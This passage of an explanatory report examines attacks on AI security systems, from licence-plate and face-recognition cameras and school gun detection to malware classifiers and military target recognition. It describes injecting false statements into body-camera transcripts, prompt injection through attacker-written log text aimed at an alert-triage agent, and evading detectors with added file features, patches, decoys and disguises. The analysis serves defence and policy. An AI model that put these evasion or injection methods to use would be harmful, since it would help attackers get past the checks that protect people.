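Lawmakers have mostly addressed privacy and misuse by the police, not security. Land Line cites a count of 24 states with plate-reader laws, about 18 of which limit how long agencies can keep the data. Missouri's governor signed an order that requires agencies to delete most plate data within 30 days and forbids combining plate readers with face recognition. The order binds state agencies and state-funded police departments, while other local agencies may follow it voluntarily. Florida revoked the permits for plate readers on state roads, but 98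 per cent of the readers stand on local roads or private property, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras are officially banned on state roads in Florida*. California's legislature has failed five times to regulate Flock cameras, most recently this year, as LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) reports. Two members of Congress announced a bill that would use highway funding to press states to restrict the cameras.

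Deletion rules nevertheless have a security benefit, because someone who breaks into a database that keeps 30 days of records gets a month of a person's movements instead of several years.

### Reports drafted from recorded speech

Software can also draft an officer's incident report. A body camera records the sound, speech recognition turns it into text, and a language model rewrites the text as a narrative for the officer to correct and sign. The microphone picks up everything within range, so if a film is playing in the room, its dialogue can enter the transcript along with what people there say. Unless the software separates the two, the model may describe an event from the film as something that happened at the scene.

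Someone could deliberately feed false information to the model through the same microphone that accidentally picks up a film. A suspect could make remarks for the microphone, or a friend could play a recording in the next room. This resembles prompt injection, except that a false statement of fact is enough, without any instruction to the model.

When an officer writes a report from memory, a lie told by a witness usually appears as that person's claim, such as "the neighbour said that the man had a knife". An AI draft based on a jumbled transcript can leave out the neighbour and state that the man had a knife. The officer may never have heard the remark and cannot say who made it. Officers can also exploit this weakness. An officer who shouts during a struggle that the suspect is reaching for a gun puts that claim into the transcript, whether or not it is true.

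The officer was present at the incident, so his check is stronger than that of an operator who sees only a system's output. He will probably notice an absurd event from a film. He is less likely to question a plausible sentence, such as one saying that a man refused to show his hands, and an attacker would choose that kind. Listening to the recording again would reveal the error, but it would take up the time that the software is supposed to save. Linking each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would make the check faster.

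The way such software works makes these attacks possible. That is a reason to test for them, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried one out.

### A missed suspect and an innocent person stopped

The threshold in a face recognition system shifts errors between missed suspects and innocent people. In an invented example, 50,000 people pass a camera in a day, and 5 of them are among the 10,000 people on the police list. The system compares every face with the whole list. If it wrongly matches one comparison in a million, an innocent passer-by sets off an alert with a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alerts but catch fewer wanted people:

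| False matches per comparison | Wanted people caught | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 4.5 | about 500 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 80% | 4 | about 50 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 70% | 3.5 | about 5 | 41% |

Let M be the harm of letting a wanted person pass, W the harm of stopping an innocent one, and p the share of alerts that are correct. Stopping everyone the system flags does more good than harm only if pM > (1 − p)W. If the two harms are equal, p must exceed 50 per cent, and none of the three settings is good enough. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful stop, p must exceed one third, and only the strictest setting meets that threshold. If a human first compares the photographs and rejects nine out of ten false alerts but no correct ones, p at the strictest setting rises from 41 to about 88 per cent,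 which is high enough even if the two harms are equal.

M and W differ from case to case. Missing a man with unpaid fines does little harm, while missing a kidnapper may do a great deal. An innocent driver who is stopped may lose five minutes, or may face drawn weapons because the officers believe the car is stolen. A shooting is irreversible, whereas the police often get another chance to find a suspect they missed.

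The police are also more likely to learn of false matches than of misses, because a person stopped by mistake can complain, while a suspect whom the camera misses leaves no trace. A force that responds to complaints will tend to raise the threshold, which makes hiding easier. At a threshold of 0.8 the limit is about 37 degrees, so the wanted man in the earlier example has to turn his vector by only 7 degrees more to escape. An adversary who causes many false matches can therefore help others to hide. The catch rates in the table also assume that people do nothing to avoid recognition, but those with the most to lose are the most likely to prepare.

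### When evasion protects the public

Whether a missed match does harm depends on whom the police are looking for. Comiter argues that the same attack can harm a free society or protect people from oppression. In Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities use face recognition to track Uighur Muslims, glasses that defeat the cameras can protect a Uighur's religious freedom, but the same glasses can help a kidnapper at a petrol station escape a police force that is searching thousands of video streams for him. Comiter compares such attacks with encryption, which serves dissidents and terrorists equally well, and proposes that human rights organisations teach people about the benefits of these attacks.

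Comiter's own example shows the objection, since a published pattern would work for the guilty as well as the innocent. He also sees a difficulty for anyone who finds a defence. Experts argue over whether to disclose flaws in ordinary software, which are usually easy to fix once found. Attacks on AI are already public but have no known fix, so the question is whether to disclose a fix if someone finds one. Publishing it would help American police catch the kidnapper, but it would also help Chinese police track the Uighur.

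Evading face recognition probably protects people from state surveillance less well than Comiter suggests. A kidnapper needs his disguise to work once, at a time he chooses, while a Uighur in Xinjiang needs it to work every day and risks detention each time it fails. The Uighur is also unlikely to have a copy of the system to test his disguise on. Guards can see coloured glasses, and the state can ban them. A method that human observers could not notice would help him more, but it would also help the kidnapper.

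The hackers who took the Flock camera also said they meant to protect people, by finding "the secrets of those spying on us". Their copy showed the public how the cameras work, but it also exposed pictures of passing drivers to people the drivers had not chosen. Americans who object to the cameras can press a city council or a state legislature to remove them, an option that Uighurs in Xinjiang do not have.

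## Private defence: weapon detection, guard robots and network protection

Anyone who wants to guard a building can also buy AI protection. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for guns. Its customers include hospitals, shops and public school districts. In 2025 the system raised no alarm before a gunman opened fire at a school in Nashville, Tennessee, and it raised a false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, when it mistook a packet of crisps for a gun.

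### From the camera to the police

The software runs on a building's existing cameras. It searches each frame for people and nearby objects, and estimates how likely it is that one of the objects is a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, a human reviewer receives a still picture and a short video. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, says that Omnilert's own monitoring staff check the alert before it goes to the school's security personnel. Schools can also skip this check and review the alerts themselves, according to Education Week (2025).

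According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff give each alert a second check. They either validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

These checks remove nearly everything the software flags. Matthews reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of flagged objects. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the district, and fewer than 4 of those alerts would require a call to the police. Some of the other alerts show replica weapons or objects that deserve a closer look, so they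 are not all plain errors.

Omnilert deliberately accepts many false alarms. It told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The condition used earlier for face recognition, pM > (1 − p)W, indicates how much this choice depends on the reviewers. If p, the share of alerts that need the police, is 1 per cent, sending armed officers to every alert that reaches the district makes sense only if a missed gun (M) does more than 99 times as much harm as an armed stop of an innocent person (W). If officers went to every object the software flags, without review, the ratio would have to be about 2,500. A massacre may be that much worse than a frightening search, but an armed stop can also end in a death.

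Reviewers see only the pictures the software flags, so they cannot correct its misses. Education Week reports that developers use reviewers' decisions to refine the software, but this feedback is limited because it contains no information about guns the software never flagged.

### The gun that no camera saw

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old pupil took a pistol into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering, according to the Metro Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School Shooting Case Investigative Update*. He killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Omnilert's software was running in the school but raised no alarm before the shooting.

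According to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the school district said that the gunman had been too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible. In a later statement, printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that only one of these was in the cafeteria, pointing at a different part of the room. As far as the company knew, the gunman had kept his pistol hidden until he reached the cafeteria. Omnilert is defending a lawsuit over the shooting, so it has an interest in this account. But it also said that the cafeteria camera later flagged police officers' guns, which others can check against the system's records.

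If the account is right, the model was correct not to raise an alarm, because no gun was visible in the images. The problem was camera coverage, which a more accurate model would not have fixed.

An alert might have come too late in any case. The chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after it detects a weapon, and the shooting lasted about 20 seconds. Omnilert advertises a best case of five seconds from detection to response, which might have left time to lock doors elsewhere in the building. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that such software has almost no chance of preventing a school shooting, because gunmen usually keep their weapons hidden until just before they use them. The district replied that the software would help against an attacker who walks in with his gun in his hand, and gave the 2023 shooting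 at the Covenant School, also in Nashville, as an example.

Nothing in the public record indicates that the gunman set out to defeat the detector. NewsChannel 5's *'I'm slipping.' 288-page diary describes Antioch school shooter's plan* reports that an online diary, apparently his, complains about police at the school, but the article does not mention gun detection. He may still have known about the software, since the article could not cover the whole diary and the police had not confirmed that the diary was genuine. But a gunman has reason to hide his pistol whether or not a detector is in use.

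### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. They had finished football practice and were waiting for a lift home. The district's timeline, with the dispatch time that International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the pupils' legal complaint, runs as follows:

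| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7.21 pm | The police send officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

According to the complaint, the software gave a 90 per cent probability that the object was a gun, and a reviewer at Omnilert approved the alert. That probability is the model's own estimate, and such estimates are a poor guide to how often the objects are guns unless someone has compared them with what the objects turned out to be.

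The Inspector General concluded that the crisp packet alone had not caused the alert. The Baltimore Banner quotes the finding that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the boy's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. The company attributed the alert to the light on the packet and other problems with the image.

The district's staff did what the design required and rejected the alert within two minutes. But 15 people had received it, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it on a phone, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The Inspector General found that enlarging the picture could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The complaint alleges that the principal then sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which does not update if someone cancels the alert.

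According to the complaint, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with their guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

Nothing in the complaint or the Inspector General's reported findings suggests that anyone tried to set off the alarm. Omnilert said shortly afterwards that the system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That is a fair description of the software and the first minutes of review, but the design also allowed people who had received a cancelled alert to restart the response. The Inspector General recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, replacing text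 messages with a single app and training staff twice a year. In November 2026 the four pupils sued Omnilert, the school district and the police, and asked the court to stop the schools from using the system until they improve their training and procedures. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Where an adversary could act

Each step between the camera and the police can fail in either direction, and an adversary could try to bring about some of these failures on purpose:

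| Step | How a weapon could go unnoticed | How a false alarm could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The weapon is hidden or outside the picture | Something that resembles a gun comes into view |
| Software | The estimate for a real gun stays below the threshold | The shape, position or lighting of a harmless object pushes the estimate above it |
| Human reviewers | They never see what the software did not flag | A realistic replica convinces them as well |
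| Messages to staff and police | A real alert gets lost among false ones | Someone passes on a cancelled or forged picture |

Hiding a weapon requires no knowledge of AI, so the search cost C in the condition for a worthwhile attack is close to zero. The usual defence is a different type of sensor. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) notes critics' view that traditional metal detectors, which Antioch did not have, would probably have found the gun. Nashville has since added walk-through scanners made by Evolv. They do not depend on a gun being in plain view, but the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of falsely claiming that they detect all weapons, and the company settled the case.

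An adversary can also use a false alarm to draw guards and police to one part of a site and away from another. A false alarm can also endanger a chosen victim, as in swatting, where a hoax emergency call sends armed police to someone's home. Here, police may confront the person in the camera image, even if someone else arranged the alarm. A lawyer for the Kenwood pupils told WMAR-2 News that the county's schools have 12 false positives a day. Across 165 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks, so a deliberate false alarm would not stand out.

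Good reviewers stop most false alarms, but at Kenwood the mistake came after the review. Someone who gained control of a principal's phone could send the police a picture without fooling either the software or the reviewers. The simplest protection is to require officers to check an alert's current status with the central safety office before they act on a forwarded image. The check takes some time, which matters if the gun is real.

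### Guard and patrol robots

A patrol robot carries its camera around the site and can send an alarm or speak to an intruder. An adversary can try to deceive its sensors, as with a fixed camera, but he gains more by breaking into its software. With full control, he could watch and listen through the robot, learn the building's layout and patrol times, and send the control room a false all-clear. He could also make the robot stop or move, and a heavy robot can block a door or injure someone, which a hijacked camera cannot.

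In Brundage and colleagues' hypothetical robot case, criminals got in through the administrator's e-mail. A guard robot's own connections offer other routes. The robot typically needs a local wireless link so the owner can set it up, and often a connection to the maker's servers for updates and remote control. An attacker near the fence may be able to reach the local link. The connection to the maker gives access from a distance, and an attacker who breaks into the servers may reach many customers' robots at once.

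The damage also depends on how the maker manages secret keys. If every robot of a model contains the same key, anyone who buys one and extracts the key can use it on any other they can reach. If the robots also accept connections from one another, malicious software could spread between them without further action by the attacker. A separate key for each robot would confine the damage to one machine. Software signing, like the Secure Boot that Flock added to its older cameras, makes it harder to install altered programs.

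The owner can do little about such flaws except wait for the maker to repair them. He can disconnect the robot from the internet, but then it may no longer receive repairs and nobody can supervise it remotely. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors without going through the software is more dependable. It prevents the robot from hurting anyone, but it also stops the robot from guarding, which may be all a burglar wants.

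### Learned scores for malicious software

Companies also buy software that decides whether a file on their computers is malicious. Older products compare files with a list of known threats. A learned detector can also judge files that nobody has seen before. It turns each file into a set of measurable features, such as pieces of text and the system functions that the program calls, and combines them into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum

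s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x records whether the file has a certain feature and each weight w comes from training. The product blocks the file if s is above zero.

Such a model can learn a general bias. Suppose many harmless files in the training data come from one popular program, and the model gives that program's typical features a combined weight of −8. A malicious file with a score of 6 would normally be blocked. If its author adds those features, the score falls to −2 and the product lets the file through, although the file still does the same damage. The same addition works on every malicious file with a score below 8, so the attacker has to find it only once.

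Someone who has the product on their own computer can look for such a bias by changing files and checking how it classifies them. If they can also read the scores or reverse-engineer the model, they can work out which features matter most. Attackers already look for weaknesses in deployed detectors, as the altered phishing pages cited by Vassilev and colleagues show.

The vendor can repair this flaw by reducing the weight and sending the new model to every customer, which may take only days. But the product may then start to block the popular program, and such a false alarm can stop work at thousands of companies. The designers could instead forbid negative weights, so that nothing an attacker adds to a file can lower its score. The model could then no longer count evidence that a file is harmless, and would probably raise more false alarms. Another defence is to monitor what a program does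 while it runs, because adding harmless material to the file does not change the program's harmful actions.

### AI agents that sort alerts

Security products on a large network can produce more alerts than staff can read. A company may therefore use a language model agent to read each alert, gather related records and decide whether to close it or pass it to a person.

Much of the text in those records comes from the people the agent is supposed to catch. Attackers choose their file names and the wording of their e-mails, and they can often influence what their programs write to a log. They can use this text for prompt injection by planting instructions for the agent. Even without instructions, a plausible claim that the activity is planned maintenance could be enough to get the alert closed. An analyst can fall for the same lie, but when one agent handles every alert, attackers face the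 same system each time.

The possible harm grows with the agent's powers. If the agent only ranks alerts, deceiving it delays the response. If it can close alerts, staff might never investigate the attack. If it can also block accounts, an attacker can lock out legitimate users by making their activity look malicious.

The company can require evidence from a source that the attacker does not control, such as the company's maintenance calendar, before the agent may close an alert. It can also have staff recheck a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose that they recheck 5 per cent and that a break-in sets off 20 alerts, all of which the agent wrongly closes. The chance that staff recheck at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If the break-in sets off only one alert, the chance is 5 per cent, so sampling is less effective against a careful intruder who sets off few alerts.

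### A defence that the attacker can buy

A criminal who wants to study a commercial security product can often buy it, whereas an enemy army may have to capture a drone to study its software. The seller may be unable to tell a front company from a real one. The criminal doesn't need unusual hardware either. Omnilert advertises that one NVIDIA graphics card of the kind sold for home computers can process 55 high-definition camera streams.

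The Baltimore Banner reports that the county's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million for three years, or about $5,250 per school per year. A single small customer may pay a different price, but the figure is a rough guide to the search cost C. An armed robber who expected to gain $2,000 from each shop, after his other costs, would recover the $5,250 at the third shop.

An attacker who buys a copy of the software can study the model, but not the cameras, lighting and settings at the place he wants to enter. The outcome at Antioch depended on which cameras ran the software and where they pointed. An employee or a regular visitor is more likely to know this than someone with a copy of the software. If the purchase includes human monitoring, the attacker can also learn what the reviewers let through, but the reviewers may notice a customer whose cameras keep producing strange alerts.

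Omnilert's customers also share one product, which is in more than 600 schools in 50 districts, according to a count that Matthews cites. Omnilert (2026) lists government offices, healthcare organisations and large companies among its other users. An exploit that depends only on the model could work at many of these sites, but the vendor can fix all of them with one update if it learns of the exploit. Customers who use Omnilert's monitoring service also share a pool of reviewers, so a wave of false alarms at some sites could delay the review of alerts at others.

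Buyers can seldom test the systems they have bought. If a school walks a replica gun past its cameras 60 times, a system that misses 5 per cent of guns under those conditions still has about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging it every time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The test also covers only the angles and lighting that the school thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

Schools therefore rely heavily on what the vendor tells them. In May 2026, a pupil wounded at Antioch sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he claims that Omnilert failed to warn buyers that detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. Omnilert could be liable for that even if the software worked as designed. The complaint also cites old versions of Omnilert's website, which promised "unparalleled reliability". Omnilert reportedly removed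 that language after the shooting and added a warning about false alerts. Courts generally do not accept such changes as proof of liability, so as not to discourage companies from making improvements.

Requiring vendors to disclose these limits would help schools decide where to put their cameras, but public disclosure would also help attackers. Vendors could give customers the details in confidence, although an attacker who bought the product would get them too.

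## Military target recognition: disguise, decoys and captured drones

An army can rarely buy its enemy's target recognition software, but it controls much of the software's input. Soldiers have long hidden vehicles under nets and drawn fire with dummies, and they can try the same against a program that searches aerial pictures for targets.

### How a detector finds a target

A detector marks an object's location in a picture, usually with a rectangle, and labels the object, for example as "aircraft". Many detectors use a convolutional network, in which the first layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as the outline of a wing. The network scores each label for each candidate rectangle, and the software reports the rectangles and labels that score above a threshold.

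Suppose a simplified aircraft detector adds up its evidence z and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum, z, starts at −3 because most rectangles contain no aircraft. A clear wing outline adds 3, the engines add 2 and the tail adds 1. For an ordinary bomber, z is 3 and p is about 0.95. If something breaks up the outline so that the wings add nothing, z falls to 0 and p to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the software does not report the bomber, even though its engines and tail are clearly visible. In a real network, the evidence does not divide so cleanly into parts.

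Like any trained model, the network has learned only patterns from its training pictures and has no concept of an aircraft. Researchers use the term "distributional shift" for a difference between a system's training data and what it encounters in use. Snow or new paint can cause this shift by accident, and an enemy can cause it deliberately, without access to the model, by guessing what the training pictures lacked.

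### Eight Marines and a robot

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a well-known test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch its robot without being detected.

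All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The pair under the box giggled the whole way, so a human guard would have caught at least those two.

Nothing in the account suggests that the Marines had inspected the model. They were able to evade it because they had supplied its training data and knew that the data mostly showed people walking.

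The story comes from the recollection of Phil Root, a DARPA official, and includes no measurements. Eight attempts is also a small sample. A system that caught 30 per cent of such attempts would miss eight independent ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.7^8 ≈ 0.058), and the attempts by Marines who worked in pairs were not independent. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The test is better evidence of how quickly people find such tricks than of how often the tricks would work today.

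### Tyres on the bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres on top of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone, a defence news site, counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres on them. A year later DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

The War Zone inferred from the timing that the tyres were meant to disrupt missile targeting. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, reportedly with a seeker that compares an infrared image with stored pictures. Others suggested that the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

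Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said at a public event in September 2024 that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as confirmation of Russia's purpose in using the tyres. But her quoted remarks were about models in general. She did not name a model or give an error rate, and a missile's image-matching seeker may work differently from the models she had in mind.

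The pictures prove that the tyres were there, and an informed official says that tyres can confuse vision models. It is plausible to infer that Russia used them for that purpose, but none of these reports contains evidence that the tyres ever saved a bomber.

Moore was mainly concerned with the speed of repair. She wanted users to be able to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves, because if that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Her command already tested software with its users in 90-day cycles (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, event transcript), but an enemy can change a disguise much faster than that.

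### RAND's case against the laboratory attacks

Academic research has concentrated on attacks that someone has to compute, such as a coloured patch designed to mislead a particular network, whereas the Marines and, as far as anyone knows, the Russian ground crews computed nothing. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), written for the US research organisation RAND, examined whether computed attacks would work in war.

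The researchers imagined a US force, Blue, looking for a valuable object that an enemy, Red, wants to hide. Blue has airborne cameras, intercepted speech and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through vegetation. AI searches all three sources, and people check whatever it finds. The researchers assumed that Red has to change the object or its signals physically, because if Red could get into Blue's network to alter the pictures there, it could also do more destructive things.

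The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model to fool it. The target was a simple classifier for CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about it. When the attacker did not have the model itself, it trained a substitute and relied on attacks that fooled the substitute also fooling the original.

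| What Red knows about Blue's model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so even the least informed attack left Blue scoring little better than chance. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that attacks require a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be so uniform that Red could easily train a close substitute for Blue's model. Collecting and labelling pictures like those used by a secret military system would be much harder. The experiment also let Red change every pixel in a picture, which would not be possible when disguising a real vehicle in a field.

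For the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches to fool three detectors, of which they had full knowledge. Patches added digitally to the pictures cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches on the Jeep could disrupt the detectors at low altitude, for instance by making them mark one Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the printed patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

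The number of pixels across a patch is proportional to its width divided by its distance from the camera. If a patch one metre wide just works at 100 feet, it would have to be 250 metres wide to work at 25,000 feet with the same camera. Reconnaissance aircraft have stronger lenses, so the patch could be smaller, but Red can't choose the lens or the viewing angle. The researchers estimated that a useful patch would be at least the size of a football field, which rules it out for anything that moves.

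They also calculated that a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or every 3.3 seconds on average, and software could join these sightings into a track. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

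The detectors also made mistakes without any patch. One of them often labelled the unaltered Jeep as a building. It had been trained on satellite pictures of towns, and none of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps.

**Radar.** In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar detector's combined score for locating and labelling targets from 57 to 32 out of 100. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which Blue can find without AI and may want to inspect.

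**Speech.** The researchers tested a computed attack that adds static too faint for people to notice, and compared it with crude changes to the recording. The model had to recognise speakers of Mandarin:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Audible static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, which its inventors designed to mislead transcription software, not to disguise a speaker. It misled that software very effectively, but stopped working when the researchers played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio. Blue can more easily notice the crude changes and include them in training. A newer computed attack had already succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of tests through the air, although such tests usually take place in quiet rooms. The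 researchers therefore thought attacks on speech systems might soon matter in practice.

### Why ordinary concealment often works better

An attack is worthwhile when n(pV − c) > C, which helps to explain RAND's conclusion. For a computed patch, the search cost C includes learning about Blue's model or training a good substitute. The cost per use c is high if the patch covers a football field, and the chance of success p depends on a camera that Red does not control. A net or a shed costs little, requires no knowledge of the model and also hides the object from human analysts.

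Zhang and colleagues also expected Blue to make repairs quickly once it notices an attack. They allowed days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to distribute it as a software update. Red would then get few uses (n) out of an expensive patch. The difficulty is noticing the attack, which they thought could depend on luck. Training troops in new procedures takes further weeks.

Their scepticism about the academic literature also came from trying to reproduce published attacks. They succeeded with many but failed with others, and suspected that some authors had picked their best examples.

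### Replies to RAND

The study covers only attacks that hide objects. Zhang and colleagues left out decoys because they lacked time and resources, and because their sponsor preferred it. Yet decoys may suit an attacker better, since he can choose where to put them and does not have to disguise a vehicle from every angle. Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from real ones. If an airfield has 10 aircraft and 30 silhouettes that a seeker cannot tell apart, only about 5 of 20 missiles will head for an aircraft. Decoys can also waste the time of the people who check a surveillance system's reports, until they begin to ignore the system. Unlike a successful disguise, however, each decoy that Blue recognises gives it a new training example.

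A second reply is that a trick can be an attack on AI even if nobody computed it. RAND found ordinary techniques more practical than computed attacks, but these can also exploit a model's weaknesses. Audible static badly misleads the speaker model but barely troubles a human listener, and a human guard would notice a moving cardboard box that a model misses. RAND's findings therefore show that sophisticated exploits are often unnecessary, but they give no assurance that military AI is hard to fool.

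David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that armies want to send AI systems into areas too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings and time to prepare. This is a reason to expect armies to put more effort into fooling AI than burglars do. Danks recommends keeping a human involved, because people usually see through attacks that fool AI, but he doubts that this is possible in surveillance, where there is too much data for people to check. In RAND's scenario, as in school gun detection, people review only what the AI has found, so they can't catch what it misses.

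The RAND study also left out attackers who break into the network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that academic attacks may fail in the field, but argues that attackers with network access often have more practical ways to reach the AI. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. CSET, the Georgetown research group, reports that Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the RAND study, has complained that policymakers pay too little attention to the risk of someone hacking AI.

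### Several sensors instead of one

Zhang and colleagues recommended sensor fusion, which combines results from different types of sensor. A painted patch that misleads a camera has no effect on radar. Blue can get some of the same protection from a single camera by analysing each picture at several sizes, since a patch usually works only at certain sizes.

The benefit depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose that each of three sensors misses a real target 10 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. An attack makes a sensor miss the target every time:

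| Rule for reporting a target | Missed, no attack | Missed, one sensor fooled | Missed, two sensors fooled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors agree | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 14% |

The second rule makes hiding much harder, but it makes decoys more likely to work, because a decoy has to fool only one sensor instead of the two it must fool under the first rule. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that a good decoy has to imitate an aircraft's signature and its daily pattern of activity.

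Real sensors also tend to fail on the same unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues examined a March 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three failed to classify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed her classification at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

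The researchers concluded that a fusion system should keep tracking an object even when its label changes. This would also help against a disguise that works only from some angles, because the system could link a brief correct identification to the unidentified object it has been tracking.

### Tests with a military red team

The RAND experiments used public data and a civilian Jeep. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have tested most attacks in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. It draws a more cautious conclusion than RAND, considering the risks "largely unknown" because the armed forces have little ability to test the AI systems they have deployed.

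DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a team that attacks battlefield AI systems in realistic exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the targets include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on several sensors at once. DARPA will vary how much information the team gets about the target to measure how much access matters. RAND could examine that question only on tiny pictures.

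The team will also combine physical tricks with hacking. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that researchers have not yet fully explored such combinations. An attacker might, for example, hack into a system to copy its model and then design a disguise that fools it.

AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, describes four months of planning followed by nine months with four exercises. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems. No results from the exercises are publicly known. If a skilled team with realistic access fails to find affordable attacks, that will support RAND's view much more strongly than the Jeep experiment does.

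### Jamming, false signals and drones that can see

Long-range drones usually navigate by satellite. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing how long the signal takes to arrive. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with radio noise. A spoofer instead transmits false signals that resemble the real ones. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one satellite's signal appears to arrive a microsecond late, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 300 metres. Unlike a jammed drone, which detects that it has lost its position, a successfully spoofed drone flies to the wrong place without detecting the error.

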